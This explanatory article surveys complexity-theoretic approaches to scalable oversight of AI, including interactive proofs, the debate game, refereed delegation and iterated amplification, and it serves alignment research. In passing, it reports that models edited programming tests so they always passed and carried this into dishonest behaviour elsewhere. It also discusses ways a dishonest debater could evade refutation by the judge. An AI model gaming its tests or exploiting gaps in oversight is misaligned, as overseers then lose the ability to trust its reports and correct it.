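# Complexity theory and the oversight of powerful AI by a limited human judge

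## The problem of a limited judge and the complexity theory behind it

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people could not have produced themselves and cannot fully check. One branch of it uses tools from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. Theorists have known since the 1980s that a judge with little computing power can reliably check computations far larger than it could perform itself, as long as its exchange with whoever did the computing follows the right rules. Since 2018, several research groups have tried to turn those results into methods for training AI.

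Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model towards whatever scores well. A program can often score sums or computer code, but much other work needs a human judge, who may not be able to score it reliably. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices that have more than one reasonable answer, and it must follow unstated rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to grade the result. Wrong grades also do damage. Li and colleagues cite programming exercises in which models edited the tests so that they always passed, and cases where this habit spread to dishonest behaviour on tasks unrelated to code.

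Sometimes the judge could check the work but lacks the time or money to do it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a long legal contract, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A lawyer could read every clause, but paying lawyers to do that for each training example would be too expensive. Complexity theory treats both problems, being unable to follow the work and lacking the time to read it, as a shortage of computation.

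### What a limited judge can settle alone

The judge, called the "verifier" in complexity papers, decides the outcome and is either a person or an algorithm standing in for one. The prover is a powerful party who tries to convince the judge and may be dishonest.

Theorists usually model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. This means that if the question is n symbols long, the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while an exponential running time of 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, too many for any computer to finish in practice. The model is crude because a running time of n⁵⁰ also counts as polynomial, and no person could carry out that many steps.

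Babai, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, told their early history as a fable in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990). The characters make the main classes of problem easy to picture. King Arthur has ordinary powers of reasoning and little patience. The magician Merlin can compute anything, but nobody trusts him.

Arthur first wants to marry off 150 knights to 150 ladies, using only couples who like each other. This problem is in P, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. There are far too many possible pairings to try them all, but well-known methods can still find a complete set of couples or establish that none exists. If none exists, Merlin can show Arthur why by pointing out, for example, 79 knights who between them like only 78 ladies.

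Next, Arthur wants to seat the knights at the Round Table so that no two neighbours fight. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this problem, but if Merlin produces a seating plan, Arthur only has to check 150 pairs of neighbours. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a judge can check in polynomial time when given a short proof. In the fable, no peaceful seating exists. Merlin knows this, but nobody knows of a short written proof that he could always give in such a case, and Arthur sends him to prison.

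PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example comes from the word game in which players take turns naming places, each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, and nobody may repeat a name. The problem is to decide, given the list of allowed places, whether the first player can force a win. An algorithm can try every line of play one at a time, reusing the same memory, so it only needs to store the current line, but the number of lines can grow exponentially. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give two other examples: perfect play in turn-limited Go, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps when its state at any moment is small.

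NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in exponential time, given an exponentially long proof. Suppose a round table has a seat for each of its guests, who are numbered with every 100-digit number, and a short rule determines which guests get along. The question of whether everyone can sit between two people they get along with fits on a page, but a seating plan showing that they can would be too long for anyone to write down.

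Each of these classes contains the one before it. Theorists believe that P, NP and PSPACE all differ, but nobody has proved even that P is smaller than PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues connected complexity theory to AI training. Tasks that people can demonstrate, such as labelling a photograph, correspond to P. Tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as making a robot do a backflip, correspond to NP. For harder tasks, a person cannot judge the work even after seeing it, perhaps because the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. Scoring outputs directly then stops working, and the judge needs other help.

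### Two opposed players and a referee

An opponent is one source of help for a limited judge. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) defined a machine whose computation can branch in two ways. At an "existential" branch the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a "universal" branch it accepts only if every continuation does. *Favorite Theorems*, a 2006 post on the research weblog Computational Complexity, recasts this as a game. Player 1 picks the continuation at existential branches, player 2 picks it at universal ones, and player 1 wins if the machine ends in an accepting state. The machine accepts exactly those inputs on which player 1 has a winning strategy.

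Chandra and colleagues proved that the problems such a machine can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. Half of this is easy to see from the word game, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can explore any short game line by line. The other half is more surprising, because any computation that fits in polynomial memory can be expressed as a short game between two players, even if it runs for exponentially many steps.

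A referee in such a game can follow one match, check that the moves are legal, look at the final position, and learn the answer to a question that might have taken exponential time to work out. This works only if both players play perfectly. If player 1 defends a false claim and player 2 misses the refutation, player 1 wins and the referee has no way to notice the error. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems are the players and a person is the referee.

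### One prover and a judge who asks questions

Could a judge manage with only one powerful party, and an untrustworthy one at that? Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and Babai independently of them, introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s to study this. The prover and the judge take turns sending messages, the judge runs in polynomial time and may toss coins, and after a polynomial number of messages the judge accepts or rejects. In Babai's definition the protocol has to meet two conditions:

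- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover who follows the protocol convinces the judge with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover convinces the judge with probability above 1/3, whatever strategy the prover uses.

The exact values 2/3 and 1/3 are not important, because the judge can repeat the exchange and go with the majority, which makes the chance of error shrink exponentially with the number of repetitions. With two opposed players, completeness means that the player defending a true claim wins whatever the opponent does, and soundness means that the player attacking a false claim wins whatever the opponent does.

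A judge who can question a prover can check some claims that have no known short written proof. The lecture notes *Lecture 18* give a standard example. Two networks of dots and lines count as the same if relabelling the dots turns one into the other. A prover can show that two networks are the same by giving the relabelling. To test a claim that they differ, the judge secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy carries no information about the judge's pick, so any prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance that a lying prover answers correctly in ten rounds out of ten is below one in a thousand.

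For some years interactive proofs looked like a modest extension of NP. Babai thought it plausible that they could not even cover claims such as "no peaceful seating exists". Then on 13 December 1989 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced by e-mail a protocol for the permanent. The permanent of an n × n grid of numbers is a sum of products. Each product multiplies n entries, one from each row and each column, and the sum covers every way of picking them. The permanent is extremely hard to compute. Merlin can encode the number of peaceful seatings in a permanent, so "there is no peaceful seating" becomes "this permanent is zero".

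Merlin first states a value for the permanent of the whole grid. A standard formula expresses this permanent as a weighted sum of the permanents of n smaller grids, so Arthur asks Merlin for those too and checks that their weighted sum equals the first value. If the check passes but the first value was false, at least one of the new values must also be false, though Arthur does not know which.

To check Merlin's values for the smaller grids, Arthur merges the grids two at a time. For grids A and B, he forms the blend (1 − z)A + zB. The permanent of the blend is a polynomial in z of degree at most n, the number of rows, and Merlin has to send its coefficients. Arthur checks that the polynomial gives Merlin's earlier values at z = 0 and z = 1. If it does but either value was false, Merlin's polynomial is wrong, and it can agree with the true one at no more than n points. Arthur then draws a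 random value r from a pool of N numbers and asks about the blend at z = r. Except with probability at most n/N, Merlin is now committed to a false value for that single grid.

Arthur and Merlin repeat this until one grid is left, then expand that grid into smaller ones, and continue until they reach a single number that Arthur can read for himself. If Merlin lies at the start, he has to lie at the end too, and his overall chance of escaping detection is below n³/N, which Arthur can make as small as he likes by choosing a large N.

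On 26 December, thirteen days after that e-mail, Adi Shamir announced that he had extended the technique to all of PSPACE. The journal version, *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992), states that with randomness and interaction, the proofs that a judge can verify in polynomial time are exactly those that a machine can generate with polynomial memory. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. *Lecture 14* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) connects this theorem to the older result by noting that a polynomial-time opponent who tosses coins is as useful as the clever opponent in an alternating game. Babai also reported that by January 1990 he and others had shown that two provers who cannot communicate can let a polynomial-time judge verify proofs for any problem in NEXP.

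### Human judgement as an oracle

All of this assumes that the claim has an exact mathematical form, so that the judge could in principle look at every part of the computation behind it. Questions such as whether a contract clause is fair, or whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, have no such form. No readable program answers them, so one can only ask people.

In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers an algorithm's question in a single step, without showing how it reached the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle that takes a question and returns yes or no. In their model, the oracle can also represent other feedback with no readable inner workings, such as search results or a camera's output. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) likewise treats both human judgement and external databases such as the web as oracles.

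*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion essay to the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, gives the example of a researcher who wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical model. Most of these steps are mechanical, but "Does this study contain clear flaws?" is a query to the oracle, and the full task may need hundreds of such queries.

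Modelling people as an oracle lets us measure human labour by counting the judge's queries, because an actual person answers only those. When an AI consults the oracle, it predicts what a person would say from what it learned in training, so it can reason at any length without using more human time.

The simplest version of the model idealizes people by assuming that they answer instantly and always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyze a noisier version, in which each answer is a random draw. The model treats human judgement as a black box, so the protocol can't use anything we might know about how it works. This limits which results from complexity theory apply. The protocol for the permanent depends on turning the computation into polynomials, which nobody can do with a black box, and IP = PSPACE fails in general when the computation includes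 oracle queries.

### When oversight scales

A polynomial-time judge is a sensible model when the problem would otherwise take exponential time. It is much less useful for the computations that real AI systems perform, because those are also polynomial and the judge could redo the work. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) faces the same problem in studying how a weak device could hand a job to an untrusted server, or how a research project could distribute pieces of a calculation to volunteers' home computers. It requires verification to be considerably faster than computing. Oversight of AI likewise scales when the judge's work grows much more slowly than the computation being checked. In the contract example, a person would read a handful of sentences whether the document was ten pages long or a thousand.

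A protocol can meet that requirement and still be useless, for instance because telling the truth is too expensive. Four measures are needed to compare protocols:

1. The judge's cost, meaning the judge's running time and, where people are involved, the number of queries to the human-judgement oracle.
2. The honest AI's cost. If defending a true claim takes exponential time, no real system can do it, and the completeness guarantee is empty in practice.
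3. The dishonest AI's power. The strongest guarantees hold against a cheater with unlimited computing power, and weaker ones hold only against a cheater who is also bounded.
4. The problems covered.

The classical results come out as follows.

| Proof system | Judge's cost | Honest prover's cost | Dishonest prover's power | Problems covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short written proof | polynomial | no bound | unlimited | NP |
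| Game with a referee (Chandra and colleagues) | polynomial | no bound | unlimited | PSPACE |
| Interactive proof (Shamir) | polynomial | more than polynomial | unlimited | PSPACE |
| Delegated computation (Goldwasser and colleagues) | close to linear in the input's length, plus a term for the number of parallel stages | polynomial | unlimited | polynomial-size computations; large savings only when they split into few parallel stages |

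The protocols in the top three rows require very little computation from the judge but a great deal from the honest prover. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this, calling their complexity results "analogies only", and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Goldwasser and colleagues made the honest prover's work feasible while keeping soundness against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. But their protocol saves the judge much work only on computations that can be divided among many processors. The judge also needs a complete description of the computation, so no step can consist of asking a person.

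## The debate game and why it reaches PSPACE

The debate game of Irving and colleagues puts a person in the referee's place. It has two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, and five steps:

1. Alice and Bob both receive a question.
2. Each of them states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge's instructions might be to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
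5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training adjusts each of them to win as often as possible.

The same model can play both sides, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The model only has to debate during training, and afterwards it can stop at step 2 and just answer. To save human time, the developer could also train a second model to predict the judge's verdicts and let it score most of the debates.

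Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's preference flips with each statement, so the debate should end only when one debater has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska, and she would lose.

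### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question, and the answer could differ between settings.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with a photograph that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. The photograph shows a cat, but Bob claims it shows a dog. Each debater can say anything, but can reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. Alice says that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie for each fact that Alice brings up, and all his lies have to be consistent. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. Irving and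 colleagues played this game informally with human debaters and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they ran no formal experiment.

"AI Safety via Debate" lists three further hopes that depend on its central claim being true. The first is that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that self-play training would get close to such an equilibrium. The third is that the resulting AI would be about as capable as one trained with no safety measures. None of these follows from the complexity theory, which assumes that the debaters already play perfectly.

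### From direct answers to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads some text and accepts or rejects it. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The range of questions H can settle then depends on how many statements the debaters make.

With no statements, H must answer the question q alone, so it can only settle problems in P. With one statement, Alice offers evidence x and H checks it, so H can settle problems in NP. With two statements, Alice offers x and Bob answers with an objection y. Suppose the question is whether a given circuit could be rebuilt with at most 100 components. Alice proposes a circuit within that limit, Bob looks for an input on which the two circuits behave differently, and H runs both circuits on that input. Alice can win only if some circuit within the limit survives every objection.

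The table writes ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every".

| Statements | Alice can force a win if | Problems covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | H(q) accepts | P |
| 1 | ∃x: H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| a fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … : H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) accepts | ΣₙP, the nth level |
| polynomially many | the same, with the number of statements growing with the question | PSPACE |

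The last row is their Theorem 1, which states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof uses a textbook theorem that turns every PSPACE problem into a formula that alternates between ∃ and ∀. Alice makes the ∃ choices and Bob makes the ∀ choices.

Most of the argument is the textbook theorem, whose proof is a kind of debate. Suppose a machine has limited memory, and a snapshot is a full record of its state at one moment. If a snapshot takes s bits, there are only 2ˢ possible snapshots. A machine that repeats a snapshot will loop forever, so a machine that finishes must do so in fewer than 2ˢ steps. We can have the machine wipe its memory before answering, so that only one snapshot means "yes", and then stay in its final snapshot.

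Alice claims that the machine goes from its starting snapshot to the "yes" snapshot in 2ˢ steps. She must then write down the snapshot at the halfway point. Bob picks one of the two halves to dispute, Alice gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After s rounds they are arguing about a single step, and the judge checks whether the machine's rules allow it. Let R(a, b, t) mean that the machine gets from snapshot a to snapshot b in t steps. Then R(a, b, 2t) is true exactly when R(a, m, t) and R(m, b, t) are both true for some midpoint m. Alice's choice of m corresponds to ∃, and Bob's choice between the two halves corresponds to ∀.

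If Alice's claim is true, she gives the real midpoint each time. Both halves are then true, so her next claim is true whichever half Bob picks, and she passes the final check. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she gives, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half each time, until Alice has to defend a single step that the machine could not have taken. With snapshots of 1,000 bits, a 1,000-round debate covers a computation of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹.

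The proof doesn't limit how much computation the honest debater needs. In general, Alice has to know the state of the machine's memory after 2ˢ⁻¹ steps.

### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues also apply the halving method to counting the prime numbers up to some limit. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but there are exponentially many to check.

Six of the numbers from 1 to 16 are prime: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to seven. Bob then picks the half where she is lying.

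| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number | How Alice splits her claim | Bob disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 15, 0 in 16 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge did four small additions and tested one number, without ever learning the true numbers in the third column.

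Alice could have put the lie elsewhere, for example by claiming five primes in 1–8 and two in 9–16. Bob would then have disputed 1–8, and she would have ended with a false claim about some other number. If her halves hadn't added up to seven, the judge would have caught her immediately. If she had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had to dispute a true claim in every round and would have lost.

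The length of the debate grows very slowly with the size of the problem. A debate over how many primes have at most 100 digits takes 333 halvings of the range and one primality test, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps.

This method doesn't depend on prime numbers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives a general version that sums any function over all strings of d bits. Each of the two provers defends a total while the other attacks it, and the judge looks up only two values of the function. The function can be a black box, so looking up a value could mean running an experiment.

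They use this to choose between two machine-learning models. Their motivating example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact, where checking one prediction means making the proteins and imaging them in a laboratory. For right-or-wrong predictions, the judge needs only one such check to pick a model whose error rate is, with high probability, at most (1 + ε) times that of the better model, for any ε above zero the judge chooses. The provers need exponential time in general, and Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid that for all models.

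### Why one path can stand for the whole tree

The possible prime-counting debates form a tree, with the full range at the root and the 16 numbers as leaves. Each range branches into its two halves. Alice's claim about the total depends on every leaf, but the judge looked at only one. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching professionals play Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, yet a single game between strong players is evidence about which opening was better.

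The path is evidence because Bob chose it. He wants to lead the judge to any flaw in Alice's claim, so if he ends up at a true claim, there was probably no flaw. This reasoning fails if Bob can't tell which half is false. If he picked halves by tossing a coin, he would reach the number 15 in the example only one time in 16. With 100-digit numbers, his chance of finding a single false leaf would be about one in 10¹⁰⁰, so Alice could lie with almost no risk of being caught.

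So Bob must be able to find the false branch at every level. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute, which is one reason to use the same model for both. Equal strength is not always enough, because some arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

The judge must also accept that one refuted point decides the whole debate. Competitive debaters lose marks if they leave an opponent's arguments unanswered, but here Alice can ignore nine of Bob's points and win by refuting the tenth. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. The rule is also awkward for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, since each piece is easy to attack. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters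 state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfidence.

Halving also fails when the computation involves chance. Suppose Alice claims that a fair coin, tossed 1,000 times, came up heads every time. Bob can narrow the dispute to any single toss, but one toss landing heads is plausible, so each step passes the check even though the overall result is extremely unlikely. One could fix all the random outcomes in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play that game, and they left the problem open.

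They are also careful about what Theorem 1 implies for human oversight, since its judge never makes a mistake. The analogy gives them hope that the quality of human supervision need not limit an AI's abilities. Experiments are needed to find out how well real people would judge real debates.

### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

The language models of 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so the first experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise a digit from six pixels chosen at random from its strokes. It got 59.4% of the images right.

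Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They named their digits, then took turns revealing pixels, three each. They could not lie about a pixel, but the liar could choose pixels that made the image look like something else. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the six pixels better. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search.

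For each image, Irving and colleagues ran the debate against all nine possible lies and counted the judge as correct only if the honest debater won every time. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four pixels from 48.2% to 85.2%.

The judge was much less accurate when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit. In a second version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, and accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This fits the theory, since a debater who can change its story halfway through has more ways to escape refutation. The lies that worked were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this came from the rule against revealing blank pixels, because an honest debater allowed to reveal them could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where the 8 would have ink.

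The experiment used debaters that knew more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters that reason better. It also involved no training, so we can't tell from it whether models would learn to play this way.

### When debaters can only show evidence

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed an abstract version of the digit game. In it, the world is a long list of features, the question depends on some of them, and each statement truthfully reveals one feature. The judge starts with the correct probabilities, updates them after each statement and stops after N statements from each debater. If the question depends on at most N features, the honest debater wins, because they can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on N + 1, the verdict can be as wrong as possible.

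They describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose 16 features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether all of them are 1. They are, but each debater has only eight statements. After the honest debater has revealed eight 1s, the judge still puts the chance of a "yes" at 1 in 256. The liar only has to talk about something irrelevant.
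- **Unstable questions.** Suppose the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. As long as one feature is missing, the judge is at 50–50. If the judge expects 1s to be rare, it is even worse, because the judge becomes confident after each statement and changes sides whenever another 1 appears.
- **Distracting evidence.** The liar reveals something that looks damaging but has an innocent explanation, and the honest debater has to spend one or more statements explaining it. Enough of these will use up the judge's patience.

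The prime-counting debate avoids the first two problems because Alice can make claims about whole groups of features. On the odd-or-even question, she states whether each half of the list contains an odd number of 1s, Bob picks a half, and after four rounds the judge looks at one feature. On the unfair question, the honest debater says all 16 features are 1 and challenges the liar to name one that isn't. Kovařík and Carey also think such high-level claims, and holding debaters to them, are probably critical to debate's success.

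### Earlier work on competing provers

Computer scientists had studied judges with two opposed provers for decades. Canetti and colleagues trace the idea to work by Feige and others in 1988. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, in 1997 Feige and Kilian completed the proof that such a judge can settle exactly the problems in EXP if the exchange can last for polynomially many turns. EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. It contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP.

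The extra power comes from secrecy. According to *Class Description*, a catalogue of complexity classes, the judge in these games can hide information from the provers, and the games only reach PSPACE if all the judge's coin tosses are public. In the 2018 debate game, everyone sees everything. Feige and Kilian's proof also relies on turning computations into polynomials, as the protocol for the permanent does, so it doesn't carry over to computations that consult human judgement.

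Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a debate between two candidates, heard by a voter who has time for only a tiny part of it. They proved that a judge who tosses a few coins and reads only a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The closest precedent in practice is a method for renting computing power from servers that the client doesn't trust. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), have the client give the same job to several servers, and the client gets the right result as long as one of them is honest. With two servers, the procedure that *Specular* (2022) outlines goes like this:

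1. If the servers report the same result, the client accepts it.
2. If they disagree, they halve the computation repeatedly to find the first step where their records differ. At each halving they send only a short fingerprint of the machine's state, so the client never has to read the whole memory.
3. The client asks for the state just before the disputed step, checks it against the fingerprint that both servers agreed on, and carries out that one step itself.

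This is the halving argument from Theorem 1, but the honest server only has to run the program and keep a record, so its work is polynomial whenever the program's running time is. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it holds only against servers that lack the computing power to find two different states with the same fingerprint. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a working prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

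Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside a main blockchain and posts the results to it, has used a similar game since 2020. One party defends a result, another challenges it, and the loser forfeits a deposit. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes this game as "not much different" from refereed delegation.

The original version had a weakness that also matters for AI debate. An attacker could back a false result with one account and the correct result with many others, then have the others deliberately lose to the first as slowly as possible. A lost debate is weak evidence against a claim if the loser wasn't trying to win. Alvarez and colleagues responded by making each party commit to the entire history of the computation at the start. That leaves only one defensible move at each halving, so an honest party can take over a correct claim from anyone who abandons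 it. Arbitrum has run this version on its main network since February 2025.

As Canetti and colleagues point out, refereed delegation is designed for deterministic, fully specified computations whose inputs the judge can read in full. Like the single-server protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, it does not allow for a step that requires asking a person.

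## Iterated amplification and the tree of simulated judges

Iterated amplification helps a limited judge by giving the judge assistants, while debate gives the AI an opponent. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better.

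Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for its public transport. People's snap judgements of the designs may be poor, and a developer who wanted to train an AI on real outcomes would wait ten years for each data point. A person could still make progress by asking smaller questions, such as which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Researchers call this decomposition. At the end the person weighs the answers, which takes value judgements, such as which risks are acceptable. The way the person splits the questions and combines the answers implicitly defines a good transport system, so nobody has to write down a definition.

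### The training loop

Call the person H and the current model X. To answer a question, H puts a sub-question to a copy of X, reads the reply, asks another copy the next sub-question, and after a fixed number of these gives an answer. Training then adjusts X to produce the team's answer directly. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to imitate the person's part. Four processes run at once:

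1. H and copies of X answer some questions together, and the system records every sub-question and answer.
2. H′ learns to predict H's choices in those records.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions without the person.
4. X learns to give the same answers in one go.

At the start X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H can then rely on X for easy sub-questions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. Copies of X working together only have to do a little better than X alone, so a 10% improvement from ten copies is enough to train on. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be parallelizable.

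The finished model answers without asking any sub-questions, and it may use a completely different method from the person's. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving a problem in independent pieces is often much less efficient than looking at it as a whole.

### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested whether this loop can learn anything when nobody supplies the correct answers. They used five puzzles, with a fixed program in place of H. Each puzzle came with data, such as a network of 64 points. The program could look up single facts but never saw all of the data.

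| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation powering | A rule moves each of 64 items to a new place. Where is item x after k moves? | Find where x is after k/2 moves, then make k/2 moves from there (plus one if k is odd) | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | Each variable is a number or a function of two earlier variables. What is x? | Find the two earlier variables, then look up the function | 6,000 |
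| Union find | One point in each separate tree has a label. Which label belongs to x's tree? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | Find the first stop, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the table entries matching a pattern like 0\*\*1\*0 add up to? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

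For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than this network, and used about twice as much computation per question. The comparison network needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the program. Learning to split a question took much less data than learning to answer it, and Christiano and colleagues expect the same for realistic tasks, though with larger numbers.

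The experiment tests only the learning process. The program's method of splitting questions was correct by design, and Christiano and colleagues say their results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They also had a ready-made set of training questions that covered all the sub-questions, whereas a developer would have to construct such a set for a real task.

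### A tree of people

Suppose the training works perfectly, so that X gives exactly the answer H would give with X's help. Then each copy of X that H consults also answers as H would with X's help, and so on down. X's answers therefore match those of a tree of copies of H, each of whom can consult further copies. This idealized tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each copy of H has little time, but the tree can contain exponentially many copies.

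The game of naming places, where each name begins with the last letter of the one before, shows what such a tree can do. A player who has no move loses. Suppose the allowed places are Paris, Spain, Seoul, Nepal and Lima, and the first player has just said Paris. The person at the top of the tree must decide whether the second player can force a win. The legal replies are Spain and Seoul, so for each reply she asks a copy of herself whether the first player can then force a win. If either copy answers no, she answers yes.

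The copy who gets Spain sees one legal reply, Nepal, and asks another copy about it. That copy sees only Lima and asks a third copy, who finds no place beginning with A and answers no. The answer is therefore yes after Nepal and no after Spain, so the person at the top learns that Spain wins. Counting the branch for Seoul, six people took part, and none thought more than one move ahead.

With 100 places, the tree is about 100 levels deep, though it can contain an astronomical number of people. Chandra and colleagues' theorem extends this to all of PSPACE, since it turns any computation with polynomial memory into a game with polynomially many moves. Each move can be a choice between two options, so each person asks only two questions. A tree of polynomial depth also can't do more than PSPACE, because an algorithm could work through the people one at a time, just as it can with lines of play.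 Irving and colleagues match debate to the definition of PSPACE by polynomial-length games and amplification to the one by polynomial-depth recursion.

### Complexity classes for the variants

Evan Hubinger worked out similar results for several training methods in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum. He assumes that the person is limited to polynomial-time computation, the model has unlimited computing power, and training works perfectly. A method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the person can take part in training in a way that makes the resulting model always answer correctly. The person doesn't have to be able to check those answers.

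Hubinger's proof for ordinary HCH uses a chain of people. Each person receives a snapshot of a machine's memory, works out the next step, and asks a copy what the machine will eventually answer from there. If the last person in the chain is right, so is everyone before them. Each person has to read a whole snapshot, so the method only covers machines with polynomial memory, which gives PSPACE. But the chain can be exponentially long, and a reader pointed out that a tree of that depth can do more. People could instead ask what a single memory cell i contains at time t. The answer depends on a few cells at time t − 1, and i and t are short to write down even when they are exponentially large. This covers every computation that takes exponential time, so ordinary HCH reaches at least EXP. Hubinger agreed that he had understated the result, and his post now refers to a follow-up from July 2020.

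| Method | Class reached | Support for the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating a person without help | P | Follows from the definitions |
| HCH of polynomial depth | PSPACE | Standard theorem |
| HCH of exponential depth | at least EXP | Sketch by a reader, then a follow-up post |
| Approval-based amplification, where the person scores X's answers with X's help | at least PSPACE | Short proof that reuses the one for HCH |
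| Recursive reward modelling, where a model learns to predict such scores and an agent trains on them | at least PSPACE | Short proof that reuses the one for approval-based amplification |
| "Strong" HCH, where messages can point to stored text of any length | R, every problem that some always-halting program can solve | Outline that changes a few steps of the HCH proof |

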